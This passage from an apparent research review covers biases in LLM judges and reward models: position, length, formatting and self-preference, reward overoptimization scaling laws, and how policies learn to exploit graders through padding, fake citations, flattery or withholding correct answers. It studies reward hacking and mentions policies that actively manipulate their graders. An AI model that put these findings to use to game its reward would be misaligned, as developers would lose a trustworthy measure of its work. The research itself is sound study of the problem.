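The judge model's generation explains some differences between early and recent results, but its size can matter just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released about a month apart, were near opposite ends of the June audit for position bias.

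### What a policy can control

JudgeBiasBench sorts biases partly by where the irrelevant feature appears. Length, formatting, confident tone, emotion, citations and flattery appear in the answer itself. Claims about what most people prefer appear in the surrounding prompt, and the order of the answers is part of the layout. This distinction matters in training because the policy usually writes only the answer, not the rest of what the judge reads.

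A policy can't choose the order in which a judge sees the answers. If the developer randomizes the order, position bias acts as random noise, which the policy can't learn to exploit. If the policy's answer always comes first and a fixed reference answer second, every answer in a GRPO group gets a similar benefit, which largely cancels because GRPO scores each answer relative to the group. But order matters more when two answers are close in quality, so a policy might still gain by making its answer hard to distinguish from the reference.

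The developer can also keep claims about popularity out of the judge's instructions, but a policy could make similar claims in its answer, which is also part of the judge's prompt. The CALM test puts the claims in the instructions, so it doesn't show how much they would influence the judge if they were in an answer.

A policy fully controls the length and style of its answers, but the two aren't equally easy to exploit. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown, so a policy could exploit that preference with little information about its particular judge. Padding would increase the reward from Gemini 2.5 Pro but reduce it from Claude Sonnet 4. Sharing a lineage with the judge could therefore help a policy exploit the judge's length preference, even if the judge doesn't favor its own outputs.

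The biases also vary in how often they would lead an aligned policy and one that exploits the judge to act differently. An aligned policy might use bullet points to help readers, but it wouldn't invent a source. A judge that rewards fake citations therefore separates the two policies more reliably than one that rewards formatting, even if the formatting bias changes more verdicts.

All these tests cover only features their designers thought to try, in answers the policy didn't write. If a policy never produces a fake citation during training, the judge's bias toward fake citations has no effect. The policy may also find a flaw in the judge that no benchmark includes. A fixed test can show what a judge accepts, but *Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports that acceptance alone does not predict which flaws a policy will find during training.

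## Do judges favour their own outputs, and why?

A judge may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. If this tendency extends to related models, a policy related to its judge could score higher than an unrelated model for the same work. That alone wouldn't give the policy anything to exploit, because training compares its answers with each other, not with another model's.

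### Bias or better answers

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on math, coding and multiple-choice questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tests, and the strongest judges were mostly correct when they did so. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 97% of the cases where it chose its own. But when only the other model's answer was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time.

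Even the 86% may not be self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem is poorly equipped to grade answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. They defined self-preference as the extra probability the judge gave to its own losing answer compared with the other model's. When they added this control to the designs of four earlier studies, they found the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

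The control can also reverse which of two judges looks more biased. On open-ended questions where its own answer was the worse one, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave that answer a 22% chance of being better. This was 12 percentage points more than it gave other models' losing answers, a modest self-preference. The smallest Qwen2.5 model gave its own losing answers a 50% chance, which would make it look more biased without the control, but it gave other models' losing answers the same chance, so it was mostly guessing.

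### A large effect in code grading

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found a much larger effect with newer models. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems, then judged whether each program would pass each test in a set. Running the tests gave the correct answers. The table shows how often four of the judges said a program would pass a test that it failed.

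| Judge | Its own failed tests | Unrelated models' failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-5's mistakes might be subtler than other models' and so harder for any judge to catch. To check, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's. This doesn't fully rule out subtler mistakes, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one obscure. GPT-5 failed only 337 tests, and a single bug can cause many failures, so its 38% may reflect a small number of distinct mistakes.

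The judges were also lenient toward related models. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to overlook a failure by gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, as one by an unrelated model. gpt-oss-120B overlooked GPT-5's failures more often than its own. A preference for its own work can't explain the second result. GPT-5's bugs may be hard to spot, or the two models may misread the same problems in the same way.

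More reasoning has mixed effects. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Pombal and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort in a test of simple instructions such as "no commas". All three alternatives to the default setting raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%. But they also made it more likely to overlook its own failures than those of unrelated models, with the ratio between the two rates rising from 0.98 to about 1.6. These findings are compatible because reasoning can reduce a judge's errors overall while reducing them less for its own work.

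### Comparing answers of equal quality

No program can check the answers to open-ended tasks, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing one of its own answers, shown in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. The baseline is how often the model chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

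| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. *UDA* (2025) also found that some judges rated their own answers higher than other judges did and some rated them lower, with differences ranging from −38% to +90%. In Soumik's tests, too, judges didn't consistently prefer answers from their own model family.

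The exact values depend on how well the two scoring models measured quality. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. If both models overrated Claude's answers, Claude would seem to underrate them even when it judged them accurately.

The baseline can't remove general preferences about style, which Yang and colleagues also intend it to do. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after their order is swapped, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that likes bullet points and writes many of them will get a positive score, even if it likes other models' bullet points just as much.

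*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports the largest self-preference gap, up to 73.3 percentage points. Four language models made 8,000 blind comparisons among definitions from five English dictionaries and definitions they had written themselves. Without a separate measure of the definitions' quality, the 73.3-point gap mixes bias with any real advantage. The judges also chose the first definition 65.7% of the time, which suggests that many of the comparisons were close.

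### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognize it. They tested self-recognition by showing a model two summaries of a news article and asking which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

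Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labeled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference for them on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either. This experiment shows only how a judge behaves when someone tells it who wrote the text.

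The main rival explanation is familiarity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a judge that likes predictable text will tend to like its own, without any sense of having written it.

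Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with conversations that people had already rated. Most of their judges rewarded predictable (low-perplexity) answers more than the human raters did. For four of the six judges whose perplexities they could measure, it made little difference whether the judge had written the more predictable answer itself.

Perplexity couldn't be measured for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Errors in the human ratings may explain some of this gap. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, so a fair share of the votes against it could have been mistakes, and an unbiased judge would disagree with those too.

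Perplexity can't be the whole explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences with differences in perplexity for answers in various languages and found correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4, which account for 9% to 16% of the variation.

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges. Among the programs each judge found most predictable, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own code as in unrelated models' code. Recognition made more difference, with a ratio of 1.88 for programs that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. But a judge might identify a program as its own because the code looks correct, and overlook the failure for the same reason. On the instruction-following test, the two ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09.

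### When a judge grades its student

Developers often train one model on text written by another. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title to name a judge's bias toward models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The paper therefore directly tests the effect of shared training data on judges' preferences.

The researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model, the student, on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other. When two students are compared, the leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both students' teachers, as a percentage of that average. For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% would mean that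 each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other's does.

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer was itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias is almost as strong when the judge's text reaches the student through an intermediate model, but it nearly vanishes between distant versions in the same model family. A shared brand name is therefore a poor guide to how much a judge will favour a policy. The bias score also rose with the proportion of the teacher's text in the training data, with no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

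These four rows all come from students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Students of Llama and Gemini showed a similar bias, but the scores for students of GPT-4o and Llama were only −0.1% and 1.7%. Every large effect therefore involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar outputs, perhaps because their training data overlap. If so, we would expect neither judge to favour its own student much over the other's.

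The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers, with accuracies between 30% and 53%. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the texts did differ in recognizable ways. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Changing only the wording had less effect.

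These results suggest that familiarity explains self-preference better than recognition does, at least for related models, if familiarity includes style and formatting as well as perplexity. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also finds that answer style and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference. Recognition may contribute when a judge grades its own text, but the evidence for this is mostly correlational. Real quality and question difficulty explain much of the apparent self-preference in uncontrolled comparisons.

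The leakage score also depended on how the student learned from its teacher. It was 23.6% when the student trained on the teacher's text, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers and the student trained on those choices with direct preference optimization. The second method is closer to training a policy on a judge's scores. Copying a judge's text therefore seems to pass on more of its style than learning from its verdicts does, at least over a short training run.

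### What self-preference does in training

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt, and its judge gives every answer from this policy one extra point. The extra point disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The last two columns show what happens if the judge instead gives two extra points to answer C alone, because C has the most typical phrasing.

| Answer | Fair score | Advantage | Score with +1 for all | Advantage | Score with +2 for C | Advantage |
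|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1.34 | 6 | −1.34 | 5 | −1.26 |
| B | 6 | −0.45 | 7 | −0.45 | 6 | −0.63 |
| C | 7 | +0.45 | 8 | +0.45 | 9 | +1.26 |
| D | 8 | +1.34 | 9 | +1.34 | 8 | +0.63 |

The constant bonus leaves every advantage unchanged, so it has no effect on what the policy learns, although this kind of self-preference can mislead a developer choosing between two models. With the uneven bonus, C overtakes D, so training pushes hardest toward C, the second-best answer.

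The cancellation is exact only if every answer can receive the full bonus. On a scale that stops at 10, an answer that already deserves a 10 gains nothing, so the bonus narrows its lead over the rest. Pass/fail grading is an extreme case, because leniency can help only the answers that should fail. If a judge accepts 38% of wrong answers instead of 2% and never rejects a correct one, the average score gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 0.98 to 0.62. If the extra errors are random, they only slow learning, but the policy can exploit them if they favour one kind of bug.

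A preference for familiar text would also favour some of the policy's answers over others. If the judge and the policy came from the same model, the policy's most typical phrasing would tend to be the most predictable to the judge, which would score it higher. Training would then reinforce what the policy was already most likely to write, even if the policy had no information about the judge, and its answers would become more uniform. Once the answers were all equally typical, the preference would raise all their scores equally and cancel out.

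Rewarding typical phrasing creates a divergent episode only when good work calls for something else, as when the user wanted one plain paragraph. On a routine request, an aligned policy would probably use the typical phrasing anyway.

It is unclear how large this uneven bonus is in practice, because these studies mostly compare different models' outputs. The most relevant figures come from Pombal and colleagues, who sorted each judge's own programs by length. Judges were about as likely to overlook failures in their own shortest programs as in unrelated models' programs, but about five times as likely in their own longest programs. But the longest programs probably answered different and harder problems than the shortest, whereas a GRPO group contains several answers to the same problem. A direct test would sample many answers to each prompt from one policy and check whether the judge overrates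 the most typical ones relative to a gold label.

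## What happens when a policy is optimized against a learned reward model

Measuring how much harm a grader's biases do during training requires gold labels, collected repeatedly as the policy changes. Human raters could provide them, but this would be very expensive, so the founding experiment on overoptimization used another reward model instead.

### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had already trained on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model labeled pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons, with sizes ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

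Next, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on the optimization. At first both scores rose. Then the gold score leveled off and fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, but when given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, while the gold model scored them at 0.48 and −0.34.

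### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so choosing among 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats. The gold score R is zero for the initial policy, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores. Two formulas fit the results:

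Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimization later lowers it.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). The paper's text doesn't list fitted values, so suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That is 6.25 nats, or choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 answers would lower the gold score to 1.16. It would return to zero only at 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers, so best-of-n is unlikely to go that far in practice.

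For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β. The score therefore peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gold score there is 0.90. At 100 nats the score has dropped to 0.39, and at about 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started.

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, since it gives the curve an infinite slope at d = 0.

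Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL divergence from that policy grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to how much overoptimization to expect when comparing the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

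### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small change in β shifts it substantially. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size.

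More preference data also helped, but proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, but training it on four times as many distinct comparisons did.

The size of the policy mattered little, which is surprising because a stronger model might be expected to exploit the proxy faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and neither policy was strong by current standards.

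Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the effect of data more exactly. In their model, answers have normally distributed true rewards, and a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. The best achievable gain then grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Increasing the KL budget K stops helping once K exceeds about log M, so K should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Adding data also has steeply diminishing returns, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 11%.

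Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

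A developer can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and refit the reward model. If α and β stay constant and distances add up across rounds, Gao's formula implies that splitting a run into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 4.48 from 0.90 to 2.14. This estimate is probably optimistic, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which repeated refitting slowed overoptimization, but with diminishing gains.

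### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When selection raises the proxy's score by some amount, the expected gold score rises by a fixed fraction of it:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The proxy's score exaggerates the improvement, but the gold score never goes down.

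The gold score can fall only if the proxy's error grows as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to this kind of failure. They didn't test this interpretation of the curves separately, but it agrees with the experiments on planted errors, where systematic errors did far more damage than random ones.

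They also distinguish a case in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They consider their models too weak for this and warn that the formulas may break down for models capable of it. The curves therefore describe what policies find by trial and error, not how fast a training-gaming policy would reach the same errors.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a reward model. It uses a fixed set of comparisons and raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

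The win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. When the limit on KL was loose, models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no overoptimization under IPO.

Part of the explanation is that the DPO loss constrains only the answers in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely at the start, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely then minimizes the loss. This includes a policy that chooses A and B half the time each, but also one that almost always chooses C, which nobody has rated.

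Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d, similar to the best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well. The rise and fall is a robust finding, which *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also reproduced with Meta's OPT models. The exact formula is less certain, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions against fitting one universal law to studies that use different tasks, evaluators and measures.

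### How much of the gain is length

A gold score can show that a policy is exploiting its grader without showing how. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined one likely method, writing longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets and compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, so that any remaining gain couldn't come from the shift to longer answers.

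| Dataset | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 → 94 | 27% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% |

Stack may look better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to pad.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were prompted OpenAI models, which may have favored longer answers themselves. But such a preference can't fully explain the WebGPT result, because the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, while choosing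 the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Training for length under a KL penalty apparently improved the answers in other ways too.

Removing the length bias from the reward model was difficult. On WebGPT, balancing the preference data by length lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but also cut the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would score 50%. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. Singhal and colleagues conclude that these reward models had learned little beyond shallow features of what people prefer.

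Part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real quality, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also evidence that reward rises little beyond about 100 tokens in an uncorrected reward model.

### Format, flattery and other biases

A policy can exploit several other biases in reward models fitted to human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. They also found that summarizers became too wordy when trained for quality and too brief when trained for factual accuracy, presumably because shorter summaries contain fewer possible errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

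Flattery is especially relevant to cases where the learned reward diverges from answer quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared how public reward models scored answers that agreed with a misconception stated in the prompt and answers that corrected it. On a substantial share of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

A reward model might favor the user's view because it can't identify the correct answer. To guard against this, *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. Current reward models still showed a bias toward the user's view. A policy equally able to identify the correct answer could therefore get a higher reward by withholding it. The paper also tried to remove biases by editing the reward model's internal activations, but this simple correction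 doesn't work well for flattery, because the activations that carry the bias overlap with those that carry the reward model's judgment of quality.

Correcting one bias may also just push the policy toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which a policy optimized to exploit either length or flattery alone came to exploit the other as well. This could be an early sign of a general tendency to exploit graders. A simpler explanation is that flattering answers tend to be longer, so training for either one increases both.

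In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal questions learned such features, writing longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Training lowered its accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points, turning 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is presumably more reliable. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. The policy followed the same curve of gold score against KL but stopped at a lower KL. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy's score without measurably improving the gold score. They note that this result may depend on their training settings.

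Stopping early helps if the developer knows where the peak is, which normally requires a gold label. Stopping early also doesn't change what the reward model rewards. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, WebGPT answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120, which was still longer than the original 100. The resulting policy lost to the standard one in 55% of comparisons.

Low KL does not guarantee safety either. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. GRPO software often logs KL as a per-token average. If this value was one, the total for a long answer would be much larger, but a developer watching the logged value would still have noticed little.

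In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. For example, suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². An error above 10,000 points then occurs once in 100 million answers. A policy that produces such an answer once in 1,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 10 points even though its answers are no better. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.01 nats. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average reward by at most about 0.14 points.

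If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Scores for ordinary model outputs looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, and the best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would incur about 13 nats of KL divergence while gaining around 0.02 points of reward.

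This makes the catastrophic case seem unlikely for reward models of that type. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a judge's score out of 10, rules it out. But ordinary overoptimization can happen without extreme scores, as it did with the pass/fail checker that rewarded the word "python". It is also doubtful that error is independent of quality in practice, since features such as length are related to both.

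### What ensembles can prevent

Another defense is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine them: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The invented scores below, from an ensemble of five, show how the methods differ.

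| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 12, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6.4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |

A single very wrong model can skew the average. The two cautious methods catch that error, but no method catches an error that all five models share.

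Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao's, with a gold model and small proxies, and flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, and that penalty noticeably lowered the final gold score.

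Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. Ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, but they didn't eliminate reward hacking. The formulaic formats and the wordy summaries came from policies trained against ensembles, because every member had learned to score them highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the general point that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained against it converges on the one that maximizes the members' average score, including any bias they share.

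The source of the labels may explain much of the difference between the two studies. If human raters favor long answers for bad reasons, every reward model fitted to their choices can learn the same bias. In Coste's design, the gold model supplies the labels, so a proxy that learns the gold model's preference for length counts as correct. The design therefore leaves out one of the main ways all the members of an ensemble could share an error.

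### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

To predict whether a reward model will remain reliable during training, developers usually measure its accuracy on a benchmark of ranked answers. This accuracy is a good predictor of best-of-n performance. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt, the correlation between benchmark score and performance on other tasks was 0.87.

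Accuracy is a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning. The same researchers trained policies with 17 reward models and found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similarly good results when they came from the same lineage as the policy. They reported the best checkpoint of each policy, which is sensible for choosing a model to deploy but leaves out any decline after that checkpoint.

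Other studies also find that accuracy isn't enough. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and notes that accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimization. In the DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a model's accuracy in ranking the preference data had almost no relationship to the quality of its summaries once model size was held constant.

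A reward model's benchmark score may not predict how well it works in training, partly because the benchmark contains other models' answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, which may look quite different. An error too rare to affect a benchmark score can also become common as training selects for it.

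### What a related gold model hides

The gap between a proxy's score and a careful human verdict has two parts:

proxy − human = (proxy − gold) + (gold − human)

Gao's design measures only the first. The riddle shows that the second isn't zero. The answer the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was about a pothole that lets water through a road surface. The gold model gave it 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given the sponge, so the experiment counted the pothole as the better answer.

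The problem is worse if the gold model and the proxy tend to make the same mistakes. Gao's gold model, proxies and policies were all GPT-3 models, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If all the reward models overrated confident nonsense, a policy that learned to write it would seem to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could keep their results from transferring to real settings, and that their design omits the difference between the labels and what people want.

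Eisenstein and colleagues raise the same concern about an earlier experiment at Anthropic, which trained a policy against one reward model and evaluated it with another. The two reward models learned from separate preference data, but their base models shared the same pretraining data, so the comparison may have understated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues added a second evaluator, a prompted PaLM 2 model that hadn't seen the preference data. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and their proxies from different families, Llama and Qwen. Using different families removes one source of shared error, but the proxies still learned whatever biases were in the gold model's labels.

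Gold models are also more consistent than people, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes, so their preferences may be easier for a proxy to learn. Even a perfect measure of overall quality could miss a specific harm. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies with reward models that judge images. The policies succeeded at their tasks more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. The researchers detected this only because a simulator recorded that failure separately.

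The choice of gold label is therefore critical to the question of shared origins. An experiment that checks a policy with a model related to its grader will tend to miss the errors that this model and the grader share.

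## Which errors of an AI judge does reinforcement learning find?

Four experiments from 2026 trained policies on an AI judge's score while tracking a second measure of quality that was not used in training. Their results suggest that the errors a policy learns to exploit depend as much on the policy's own tendencies as on the judge's weaknesses.

### Exposure

Under GRPO, training can reinforce a way of fooling the judge only if the policy happens to write it and the judge then accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* combines the two conditions in a quantity called exposure, the number of rewarded responses that a pattern should earn per training step:

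exposure = responses per step × rate at which the policy produces the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

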